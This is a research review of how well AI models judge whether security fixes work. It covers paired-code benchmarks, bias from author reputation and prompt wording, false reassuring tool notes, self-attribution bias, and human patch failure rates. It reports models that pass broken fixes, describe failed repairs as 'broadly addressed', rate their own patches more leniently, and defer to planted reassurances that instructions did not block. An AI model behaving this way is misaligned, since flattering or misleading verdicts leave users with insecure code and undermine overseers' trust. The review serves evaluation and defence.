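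A testing tool can also find no flaw because it never managed to attack the program. Wang and Meng describe a patch for Piwigo, a photo-gallery application, that contained a code error and broke the login page. Their testing tool spent its whole hour trying to log in, so it recorded no successful attacks and the system accepted the patch. Wang and Meng have since changed the tool to treat repeated login failures as a failed test. Iranmanesh and colleagues guard against the same problem by recording each attack as successful, blocked by the program, or inconclusive. Timeouts and broken builds count as inconclusive, and a fix gets no credit for them.

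Years without a known bypass are not strong evidence that a flaw is gone, either. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the researchers had attacks that still worked after the developers' official fix. They traced 23 of these gaps through the projects' later history and found that maintainers had closed 14, after a median of just over two years. The other 9 were still present in August 2026, and the researchers reported them to the projects, though a real attacker may not be able to reach some of them. The longest-lasting of the 14 was in plexus-utils, a library that many Java developers use to build software. Its maintainers fixed the original flaw in 2016, but the gap in that fix stayed open for nine and a half years before it received its own catalogue number, CVE-2025-67030.

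## Can a model tell fixed code from vulnerable code by reading it?

An AI auditor with no attack to rerun must judge a fix by reading the code. That judgment is useful only if the auditor reaches different conclusions about vulnerable code and its repaired version.

### Showing the model both versions

Researchers measure this with paired testing. They take a real fix from a project's history and extract the function it changed, as it was before and after the fix. The model judges separately whether each version is vulnerable, and it gets credit for the pair only if it flags the old version and clears the new one.

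The best-known collection of paired vulnerable and fixed code is PrimeVul, which contains about 7,000 vulnerable and 229,000 harmless functions from C and C++ projects. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on a newer detection system, reports that PrimeVul's test set includes 435 pairs and that the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. A model therefore has to identify what the fix changed and work out whether the change removes the danger, because recognizing careless style or a risky kind of program won't separate the two versions. This is the closest published measure of an auditor's task, which is to approve a repaired program and reject the same program without the repair.

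Scores that treat each function separately can hide a model's complete failure to tell fixed code from vulnerable code. A model that gives every function the same label is useless as an auditor, but it misses no vulnerabilities if that label is "vulnerable" and raises no false alarms if it is "safe". Many papers report F1, which combines the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. If half the functions are vulnerable, a model that flags every function gets an F1 of 0.67 out of 1.

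*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) shows that a high F1 score can be misleading. Of seven models tested on 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, at 0.672, but judged only 11% of the pairs correctly. The paper also cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o had an F1 of about 0.66 and judged 1% of pairs correctly.

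A model can also get a paired score above zero by guessing. If it ignores the code and calls any function vulnerable with probability *p*, it judges a pair correctly with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reverses a pair just as often. A coin toss (*p* = 0.5) therefore gets 25% of pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones, so a model that only guesses scores zero.

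### Paired results from 2024 to 2026

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) reported the first results on PrimeVul. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got about 13% of the pairs right, and the researchers called the performance of OpenAI's models "no better than a random guess".

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk published results for much newer models on PrimeVul and five other collections. On PrimeVul, Grok 4.3 judged 18% of pairs correctly, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 9% and GPT-5.2 judged 8%. The table gives results for their largest test, the 1,000 pairs mentioned above. The last two columns are calculated from the outcomes they report.

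| Model | Judged both versions correctly | False alarms on fixed code | False assurance on vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 56.7% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 55.5% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 55.2% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 71.7% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 83.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 73.0% | 24.4% |

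A pass from these models would add little evidence that a function is sound. If 60% of the functions the models received were sound, the formula for the share of true certificates implies that between 62% and 78% of their passes would be right. GPT-5.2's passes would be right most often, but it would pass only 16% of the sound functions, so developers would soon ignore it.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller open models, bringing the total to 68. For 37 of the 68, they could not distinguish the net score from zero. Sixty-four models gave both versions of a function the same answer more often than chance would explain. The verdicts depended mostly on the code that the two versions shared, rather than on the fix.

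Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, looked at what goes wrong in the reasoning. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat judged 10 of 30 PrimeVul pairs correctly. Its statements about individual pieces of code were almost always true, and its errors came from overlooking something or weighing the facts badly. Liu and Gao then gave it notes from a code-analysis tool and asked it to revisit its verdicts. It changed seven, and five of those changes were new false alarms on fixed code. (False notes can also move a verdict, especially when they are reassuring.)

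The models' internal activity may contain information that is missing from their verdicts. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on this activity to pick out the vulnerable version of each pair. When the two versions were about the same length, it typically chose correctly 78% of the time. The written verdicts of the six models they compared it with scored only 50 to 57% on a similar ranking task, but that task included all pairs, not just those of similar length. When the fix removed code instead of adding it, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 55%, so it may have learned to recognize added checks. That would not help an auditor much, since an incomplete fix often adds a check too.

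Specialized training has helped only a little. *MiST* (2026) reports that two models trained for security work, and then on PrimeVul's training data, judged 16 to 21% of the 435 test pairs correctly. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a more promising result, in which a group of AI agents judged 64% of the same pairs correctly after writing down how the code was supposed to behave.

*TREAT* (2025) reports a far higher figure, with GPT-4.1 judging 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs correctly. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both versions as vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs, and Qwen2.5-72B cleared both in 81.3%. No other single-model result here is close to 90.8%, even for much newer models, so it would be unwise to rely on that figure until someone reproduces it.

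### How an auditor's task differs

A model with a poor paired score might still do better as an auditor, because it would have more information. An auditor normally has a report that names the flaw, a record of the changed lines, and access to the rest of the project. In these tests, the model usually sees one function and has to decide whether it contains any vulnerability.

*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) explains that a model shown only one function may raise a false alarm because it cannot see that another function already checks the input, or miss a flaw because the conditions that trigger it lie elsewhere. For some pairs, the function alone does not show which version is vulnerable, and Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people would do on their pairs. A model that calls fixed code vulnerable might even be right, if the function contains a second, unrecorded flaw.

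The auditor's task is also harder because it requires recognizing failed repairs, which may look convincing and already stop the known attack. The vulnerable function in a pair is the original code, before anyone tried to repair it. A model can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example by flagging the old version for a flaw it doesn't have. Li and colleagues found that scoring only the verdict considerably overstates what models understand.

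Paired tests therefore give good evidence that models often miss the effect of a fix when they read a function in isolation. They don't measure the error rate of an auditor with the full report and the whole project. Several laboratories have released stronger models since these tests.

### Verdicts on actual attempts at a fix

Very few researchers have compared models' verdicts on actual fixes with the truth. Two examples are 1Password's check of its AI graders and a comparison in an appendix to *PATCHEVAL* (2025), which introduced the 230 repair tasks that Shi and colleagues later used to test EviRepair. Neither comparison gives separate rates for false assurance and false alarms.

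*PATCHEVAL* had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 write fixes for the 230 vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 then judged the fixes without running them. Their verdicts agreed with the results of real attacks and functional tests 76 to 81% of the time. *PATCHEVAL* concludes that a model judge can be a "practical and cost-effective substitute" for running the code when an approximate answer is enough.

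That conclusion looks too favorable, because most of the fixes failed. Only 43 of GPT-4.1's 230 fixes worked, so a judge that rejected them all without reading them would have agreed with the tests 81.3% of the time. In five of the six combinations of judge and fix-writer, the model judge did slightly worse than this.

The published numbers also allow an estimate of how many passes were wrong. Let *J* be the number of fixes the judge passed, *W* the number that really worked, and *T* the number of working fixes among those it passed. The judge and the tests disagree about the bad fixes it passed (*J* − *T*) and the working fixes it rejected (*W* − *T*), so

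disagreements = *J* + *W* − 2*T*.

When GPT-4.1 judged its own fixes, it passed 32, although 43 had worked, and its verdicts disagreed with the test results on about 43 fixes. *T*, the number of working fixes it passed, is therefore about 16, so about half of its passes were false assurance. Across all three fix-writers, the same calculation gives about 48 false passes out of 93 for GPT-4.1 and 71 out of 131 for Gemini.

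By this estimate, GPT-4.1 passed about 9% of the bad fixes and Gemini about 13%, lower rates than most of the models in the paired tests, but they also rejected well over half of the working fixes. If 60% of the fixes had been sound, about 84% of the two judges' passes would have been right, so the judges might look much more reliable with today's stronger fix-writers. But the bad fixes would probably be more convincing too, and the judges might pass more of them.

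The judges also seem to have seen the developers' own fix, which an auditor of a new flaw would not have. *PATCHEVAL* reports that they sometimes rejected a sound fix because it was written differently from the developers' version. Even so, one judge approved a repair to the monitoring software Grafana that did not compile. It praised the safer way of building a database connection but missed that the new code used a component the file had never loaded, a mistake that building the program would have exposed.

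Both judges date from early to mid-2025. No published study appears to test current models on a realistic mixture of complete and incomplete fixes and report false assurance and false alarms separately. This gap is serious because companies already issue hundreds of thousands of AI verdicts, according to OpenAI's figures. Nobody outside those companies can put a measured value of *b* into the formula for such an auditor.

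### When the second scan repeats the first mistake

Some workflows use the same kind of reading both to find a flaw and to confirm that it is gone. *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, March 2026) studied a full cycle of this sort. ChatGPT generated a web application for running courses, in PHP, JavaScript and Python versions. ChatGPT-5 then looked for vulnerabilities, reported each one's location with a repair plan, and changed the code. Cheng reran targeted attacks and functional tests after each repair, for up to four rounds.

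When ChatGPT-5 was given a whole application to repair, the JavaScript version was secure and working after one round, and the Python version after three. The PHP version never became both secure and functional. All eight of the model's vulnerability reports for it were complete, with evidence from the code and places to change, and the model's output described the problems as broadly addressed. From the second round on, the attacks failed, but so did all the functional tests, so the failed attacks were weak evidence that the code was secure.

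Models did better on narrower tasks. When Cheng gave ChatGPT-5 each known flaw along with the files involved and a working attack, it repaired all 20 within three rounds.

An earlier experiment by the same researcher shows more clearly how a good-looking report can lead to a repair in the wrong place. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5 the same 26 failing security tests. Every report included a repair plan, but after one round each model had fixed only 8 of the 26 flaws. In 32 of the 36 failures, the model had tried to repair the wrong place. After a second round, with the test results as feedback, ChatGPT-5 had fixed 19 flaws and GLM-5 had fixed 21.

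In both studies, Cheng lists rerunning the detection step as one of the security checks after a repair. But the published success rates come from the tests, so they don't show how often the second detection was right.

Relying on that second detection could fail if the model repeats its original mistake. Suppose an attacker can reach a flaw by two routes and the model notices only one. It reports that route, and the repair blocks it. When the model reads the program again, it overlooks the other route for the same reason and finds nothing to report. The model could also misdiagnose the flaw, ask for a check in the wrong place, and later pass the code because that check is there. In both cases, it gives the same clean report it would give for a sound program.

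Scanning several times may not help much, because a model that gets a piece of code wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. If the mistakes were independent, a model that misses a flaw with probability *m* on each scan would miss it *k* times in a row with probability *m*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *m* = 0.3, three scans would reduce the risk from 30% to 2.7%. But the error rates in the table are high even though Cichoń and Dmitruk asked each model about every function three times and used the majority verdict.

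Repeated scanning also produces more false alarms. If each scan wrongly flags 20% of sound fixes, and these mistakes are independent, only about half of the sound fixes will pass three scans in a row. *System Over Model, Tested*, a post on the clearbluejar blog, describes running two small open models over about 50 files of the FreeBSD operating system, which contained a known flaw. Both models seemed to miss it on the first run, a result that could have been mistaken for proof that the flaw was absent. A rerun found it, but the scanner had also reported many flaws that weren't real.

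### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Despite these poor results, AI has succeeded at finding real vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw used in the blogger's experiment, which had been in FreeBSD for 17 years and allowed an attacker to run code on another machine. FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* attributes three of them to an Anthropic researcher using Claude and three to the AI system of AISLE, a security company. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company's system has also found 15 catalogued flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

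AISLE also reports that all eight models it tried, some of them very small, could detect the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had found. *Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, a maker of code-scanning tools, disputes what this proves. In Semgrep's tests, no model found the flaw reliably, even when shown the right function. Semgrep says that models can find it reliably if someone first describes precisely how it works. An auditor usually has such a description, so this is mildly encouraging for AI certificates. But the model must also stop reporting the flaw once the fix is complete. AISLE accepts this requirement in *System Over Model*, which describes testing six models on both vulnerable and patched code.

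Finding flaws is also easier than certifying a fix, because a finder can try many times, discard the failures and confirm a success by running an attack. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw each time it reads the code. In 50 independent attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of finding the flaw at least once, so it will look very capable. But if the same model reads the code only once to certify it, it has a 90% chance of missing the flaw and wrongly passing the code.

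Models can be very accurate when they have a successful attack to examine. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a model judged whether AI-written proofs of concept (PoCs) triggered a vulnerability, using evidence from running them. People checked all 449 PoCs the model had accepted and agreed with it on 447. An auditor trying to show that a flaw is gone has no equivalent event to observe.

The discoveries also don't show which flaws the same systems missed, because FreeBSD's advisories list only what people and models found in April.

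## Do AI auditors defer to the author and to reassuring reports?

The paired tests gave models only code, but a working auditor sees much more. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that review tools such as PR-Agent and CodeRabbit also show the model the title and description that a contributor wrote for the change. An auditor may also learn who wrote a fix, what the person requesting the check hopes to confirm, and whether an earlier scan passed it. The verdict should not depend on any of this information, because none of it affects whether the fix works.

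### Sycophancy in the strict sense

Sycophancy, in the strict sense, means agreeing with a belief that the user has stated, though people often use the word for any verdict influenced by context. An auditor that approves a patch because the developer says "I'm sure this patch closes the hole" is being sycophantic, while one that goes easier on the patch because the developer's job title appears beside it is deferring to reputation. Most studies of security review test deference to reputation, to the wording of the task or to an earlier verdict, rather than sycophancy. Shahriar and colleagues left sycophancy out because automated reviews seldom include a user's stated belief.

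Sycophancy is also hard to measure. Researchers usually report a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes when the user disagrees. Suppose an auditor judges 100 fixes, gets 70 right, and changes 20 verdicts after the developer objects. Its flip rate is 20% whether it corrected 20 mistakes, leaving 90 right, or reversed 20 correct verdicts, leaving 50. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) raises this problem after testing eleven models on moral questions and arithmetic. It also found that how the models ranked when given an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to how they ranked when challenged without one.

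No published study appears to have tested whether AI auditors defer to the author or to reassuring reports when they judge security fixes. The closest study that Liu and Gao cite is about "code smells", which are signs of poor design. Models in that study accepted false premises in the prompt unless the researchers asked them to reason from evidence first.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models are influenced by a claim that code is correct and by the reputation of its author. The models judged correct and incorrect solutions to programming-contest problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 80.7% of the incorrect Python programs. This fell to 65.3% when a comment in the program declared the code correct, but was 81.3% when a comment implied that an expert had written it. The models are now old, and this is not quite sycophancy, because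 the claim came from the code and not from the user.

### The same code with a different introduction

Shahriar and colleagues asked eight models whether functions were safe or vulnerable, and changed only the text around the code. They used the 435 PrimeVul pairs in C and C++, plus 1,242 vulnerable functions in Java and 970 in Python. Each kind of cue had a reassuring and an alarming version, and the researchers tried two wordings of each:

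- Reputation: the author was a principal security engineer or a newly hired graduate. In the other wording, the author was a prolific contributor or a newcomer whose earlier work the project had rejected.
- Task: the prompt stressed the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a missed vulnerability. In the other wording, it asked the model to verify that the code followed security guidelines or to identify violations of them.
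- Earlier result: an automated analysis had marked the code "safe" or "vulnerable". In the other wording, the code had passed or failed its security checks.

The table gives results for the first wording of each cue on the C and C++ code. Each number is the share of vulnerable functions the model flagged when given the alarming cue, minus the share it flagged when given the reassuring one, in percentage points. A negative number means the model flagged more of the vulnerable functions when the cue was reassuring.

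| Model | Author's reputation | Wording of the task | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 (not significant) | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

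Shahriar and colleagues report average susceptibility of 33.2% to the wording of the task, 23.5% to an earlier result and 18.4% to the author's reputation. The raw differences in detection are smaller, with absolute values averaging about 22, 16 and 14 percentage points across both wordings on the C and C++ code. Of the 144 differences in the experiment, 133 were statistically significant.

The cues changed how willing the models were to flag code, but not how well they distinguished vulnerable code from fixed code. Llama 3.3 flagged 46 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when it believed a newcomer had written the code than when it believed a prolific contributor had, but it also flagged 45 points more of the fixed ones. In the reputation tests, 49% to 55% of the functions that models flagged were vulnerable. Flagging at random would do about as well, since half the functions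 in the set were vulnerable. Models that switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" often couldn't identify the real flaw. Telling an auditor to be suspicious of the author would therefore be a poor remedy, because it would mostly replace missed vulnerabilities with false alarms.

The wording of the task matters most for certificates, since people usually request one to confirm that something is fixed. Stressing in the prompt that recognizing safe code prevents delays lowered the models' detection rate by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt. Warning them about a security breach hardly changed the rate. Asking models to verify compliance instead of looking for violations also lowered detection, by about 20 points, though Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that these are different tasks. Anyone setting up an auditor should at least measure its error rates with the exact request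 it will receive.

Some models moved the opposite way. GPT-5.2 flagged 23 vulnerable functions only when the code was attributed to a security expert, and 5 only when it was attributed to a graduate. Mentioning an expert seems to have made its analysis more careful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 12 verdicts in the expected direction and 15 in the other, so the effects nearly cancelled out and the table shows little sign of them. Something other than the code still influenced these models' verdicts, although they were not exactly deferring to the author.

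Reputation had about twice as much effect on flaws that take reasoning to find (17 points) as on flaws with a recognizable pattern (9 points). Use-after-free errors, like the one in Firefox's stylesheet code, were among the most affected.

Shahriar and colleagues limited each explanation to ten words, and they acknowledge that this may have constrained the models' reasoning. The models were also given only one function and could not run anything. An auditor that reruns the attack gets some evidence that these cues cannot affect, but the cues could still influence whatever it judges by reading.

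According to Liu and Gao, however, Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in a test of 100 samples. A test of that size could miss a modest effect, but the result is evidence against assuming that any reassuring text will sway any model.

The measured effect of a prompt's wording can also shrink when researchers repeat the experiment. Jin and Chen found that models reject many more correct programs when the prompt also asks them to explain and fix the code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated their study with six models and corrected test sets, and found that this request raised the rejection rate by only 5.4 percentage points. Under the original scoring, Farrag's models rejected 20.3% of the correct programs when asked to explain and fix, compared with 60.7% in the original results. Farrag also found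 that the original study's released code never ran the tests from one of its benchmarks.

People can also exploit such cues deliberately, as Shahriar and colleagues demonstrate, and instructions to ignore the surrounding text did not prevent it.

### Reassurances and alarms

Liu and Gao wanted to know whether models can tell true evidence from false. Shahriar and colleagues had told models only that an earlier analysis had marked the code as safe or vulnerable, which a model cannot check by looking at any particular line. Liu and Gao instead used specific claims that the code itself could confirm or refute. They built a tool that lists risky operations in a function and notes which checks protect each one. They then had models audit vulnerable and fixed functions from PrimeVul under six conditions:

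1. The model received no notes.
2. It received all the tool's notes, which were true.
3. It received only true notes about the operations that the fix affected.
4. It received only true notes about other operations.
5. For a vulnerable function, the notes falsely stated that the missing check was there.
6. For a fixed function, the notes falsely stated that the check added by the fix was missing.

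Liu and Gao's study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four companies, and 16,572 audits. To isolate the effect of a note's truth, they compared each false note with true notes about the same operations. In one function from the multimedia software gpac, for example, the vulnerable version never checked whether a certain number was negative. The false note cited a line as performing this check, but the line only returned an error code, so a model could refute the note by reading that line.

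True notes raised accuracy by only two points for each of the two configurations that Liu and Gao tested fully, which was not statistically significant. False assurances substantially reduced detection for several models. Deepseek-chat caught 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances. Detection fell by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and by 13 to 14 points for two Qwen models. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any configuration. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

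As a rough illustration of the effect on certificates, suppose that 60% of fixes are sound and that deepseek-chat passes 67% of those. About 80% of the fixes it passed would be sound if the notes on the bad fixes were true, falling to about 74% if every bad fix came with a false assurance.

Accuracy alone can hide deference, because a false alarm cannot do much to a model that already flags nearly everything. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

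assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Liu and Gao calculated the assurance shift on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on fixed ones, then subtracted the second from the first to get the asymmetry. If false notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code, the two shifts would be about equal and the asymmetry would be close to zero. For deepseek-chat, the assurance shift was about 0.11 and the alarm shift about −0.12, so the asymmetry was about 0.23. They then committed to a hypothesis and analysis before testing seven models they had not yet used. The asymmetry averaged 0.16 and was positive for six of the seven.

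This qualifies the conclusion that outside cues mainly change a model's willingness to flag code. When a claim is specific enough to verify, whether the model verifies it seems to depend on whether the claim is alarming or reassuring. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that a model told that a check is missing looks for it, while a model told that the check is present has a reason to stop looking. People tend to rely on automated aids in much the same way.

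The effect varied by model and by set of functions. In the first set, qwen-plus disputed assurances more often than alarms, and false assurances did not mislead it. On a later set, they lowered its detection rate by 11 points. The detection rate of deepseek-chat fell by 6 points on that later set, which was not significant. When Liu and Gao pooled the sets afterwards, both models lost about 8 points. Among the seven new models, the exception was Kimi K2.6, which flagged most functions regardless of the notes.

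The false notes were also artificial. All of them could be refuted by reading the function alone, while a real analysis tool's mistake might be harder to spot and so do more harm. But no real tool would be wrong about every missing check. A fix-writer's summary often contains the same kind of claim, that a previously missing check now exists. Liu and Gao did not test such summaries. If models treat them the same way, that would support Shi and colleagues' decision to hide the fix-writer's reasoning from the patch reviewer in EviRepair.

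### Getting the auditor to check

When Liu and Gao asked Deepseek-chat only to check individual claims against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During audits, however, it often did not check the claims.

Instructions did not reliably stop auditors from deferring to false assurances. The most promising instruction presented each assurance as a claim to be verified, and it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On 192 new pairs, the gain shrank from 18 points to about 7 and was no longer significant. Liu and Gao had picked the best of four approaches on the same functions they used to measure it, so luck probably inflated the first result. Printing the source line that contradicted a false assurance made no difference. Removing all the assurances did not improve detection when they were false and lowered it by 10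 points when they were true.

Checking the claims before the audit, in a separate call to the model, worked better. That call compares every claim with the code, and the auditor then receives the confirmed claims and a list of those the code contradicts. Liu and Gao settled on this method before testing it on 300 unseen pairs. Deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's rate rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not significant. During development, showing the auditor the contradicted claims had worked better than dropping them.

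The extra call doubles the number of requests to the model, and it wrongly refuted only 2% of the true assurances but 45% of the true warnings. These errors did not reduce deepseek-chat's accuracy in the final test. For qwen-plus, detection with true notes fell by 5 points, again not significantly. An organization that adopts the method should therefore check whether it discards real warnings.

*Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about web applications that fail to check what a user is allowed to do. A model that judged the code directly caught fewer than half of the vulnerable versions. One that believed a tool's evidence caught more, but it flagged fixed versions more than three times as often as the first. Verifying the evidence separated vulnerable code from repaired code, but simply believing it did not. Accepting alarms without checking them can therefore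 do harm, although Liu and Gao's models usually did check.

The same paper includes a test that closely resembles an auditor's job. The researchers altered real fixes so that each contained a check that looked right but did not restrict access. Of 31 such near misses, a model asked to judge directly caught 14, the coding agent Claude Code caught 27 and OpenAI's Codex caught 30. Claude Code cleared the real fix and rejected its near miss in 24 pairs, and Codex did so in 23. These results are much better than the paired scores on PrimeVul and suggest that current agents often examine a check instead of trusting its appearance. But the sample is small and covers only one kind of flaw.

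### When the auditor wrote the fix

An AI auditor may be the same model that wrote the fix, and may even review it in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model to rate the same code change both in a new conversation, where the user presented it, and as a follow-up to the model's own work.

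Models rated their own work more favourably when it appeared as their earlier output. Ratings of bad patches rose more than ratings of good ones, so the models became worse at telling the two apart. In a test with ordinary software bugs, a working patch had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a broken one when the model rated them in a new conversation. That chance fell to 92% when the model had written the patch in its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve an insecure patch that they had just written.

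Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. In new conversations, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias, but starting a new conversation did, and it is an easy precaution. Khullar and colleagues also warn that testing an auditor on patches written by others can make it look more reliable than it will be when checking its own.

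1Password's AI graders started fresh in this way, but Mierczuk and colleagues still found a "systematic difference" in how the two models graded their own work. They averaged the two models' grades, which reduces a bias but doesn't remove it. If one grader is ten points too lenient and the other is accurate, the average is still five points too high.

Adding a second grader also does little to catch a mistake that both graders share. According to flyingpenguin's count, 1Password's graders missed about nine in ten of the Linux fixes that repeated the kernel developers' error, regardless of which model wrote the fix, presumably because both graders had the same faulty answer key. Two auditors from different companies are therefore not independent if they rely on the same faulty reference, report or test.

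Even a different model is not always a better reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed and corrected their own or each other's code without running it.

| Writer | Passed with no review | Passed after Claude's review | Passed after GPT-5.5's review |
|---|---|---|---|
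| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions but made Claude's worse, breaking 13 that had worked and repairing 3 that had not. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than whether it was reviewing another model's work. The experiment scored the corrected programs, not the reviewers' verdicts, and none of the problems involved security, so it gives only indirect evidence about how to choose an auditor. Still, the result weighs against a rule that a rival company's model should always do the checking.

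### Mistakes that remain when the author is hidden

An organization could remove many of these cues by hiding the author's name and messages from the auditor. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) did this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, where Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 anonymous AI-written patches for Django, software for building websites. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The models had the original bug report and the whole project, and could write and run their own tests.

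Every model still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings. Across all nine combinations of model and effort setting, the reviewers accepted wrong patches in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). At those error rates, if 60% of incoming patches were correct, about 70% of the accepted patches would be correct. The reviewers knew nothing about the author, so deference to the author cannot explain these errors.

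More effort did help here. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. Most rejections of wrong patches also named the defect that the stricter test had exposed, unlike many of the changed verdicts in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues.

The true error rate may be lower, because the bug reports for 32 of the 55 wrong patches may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The bugs were also ordinary ones, not vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues next plan to test how a note from the patch's author affects the same kind of review.

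## Do human reviewers catch the bad fixes that an AI passes?

In the Django experiment, even Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all tell customers to have a person approve AI-written fixes. This protects users only if that person notices faults that the automatic checks missed. Otherwise, the approval may establish who is responsible, but it doesn't make the certificate more likely to be correct.

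### How often people's own fixes fail

People also write and approve bad security fixes. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) collected the fixes for 3,094 catalogued vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects and searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the original fix. Excluding cases where all the changes landed within a day, they found follow-up changes for 440 vulnerabilities (14.2%). They read a random sample of 50 of those 440. In 26 the first fix had left the vulnerability partly open, in 17 it had introduced a new error, and 4 had both faults.

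Scaled up, this means about 7% of all the fixes were incomplete, about 5% did harm, and about 11% had at least one of these faults. With a sample of 50, the true share of incomplete fixes could easily be anywhere from 5 to 9%. It could also be higher, because this method finds a bad fix only if somebody later noticed the problem and mentioned the original fix when correcting it. The typical incomplete fix stayed in place for half a year.

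In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) found that among 25,113 open-source vulnerabilities published up to May 2025, 641 had an incomplete fix (2.6%) and 119 had a fix that introduced a new bug (0.5%). But they examined only the 1,646 vulnerabilities whose public record listed more than one patch, and Li and Paxson warn that these records often omit later corrections, so the lower rates don't show that developers have improved.

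Trail of Bits' figure for its clients is higher, at 12.5%, probably in part because its experts examined every fix instead of waiting for faults to surface. Team Atlanta's reviewers rejected 20 to 40% of passing AI-written fixes, well above all these rates. But Team Atlanta also examined every fix and counted any unexpected change in the program's behaviour as a failure, so the gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks.

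In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 26 faulty fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Some developers had treated the symptoms of a crash and missed its cause, as AI agents often do. Others had understood the cause but overlooked similar code elsewhere. In one case, they repaired several file systems but missed one called tmpfs. Still others had made a slip in the new code. One fix was supposed to clear two fields in memory but cleared the first one twice, so the second could leak data for another 1,564 days. The faulty patches changed only two or three files on average, so reviewers would have had no reason to suspect them based on size.

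Experience did not prevent such errors. Qi and colleagues found that when a first patch introduced a new vulnerability, a founder, core developer or early collaborator had almost always committed the patch. That may only be because senior people handle most of the difficult fixes. In one Linux case, a developer added a check on the names of network devices but misread the checking function's return value. The kernel then rejected most valid names, which created a new way to disrupt the system. More recently, the kernel developers' first fix for Copy Fail, a flaw made public in spring 2026, contained an off-by-one error.

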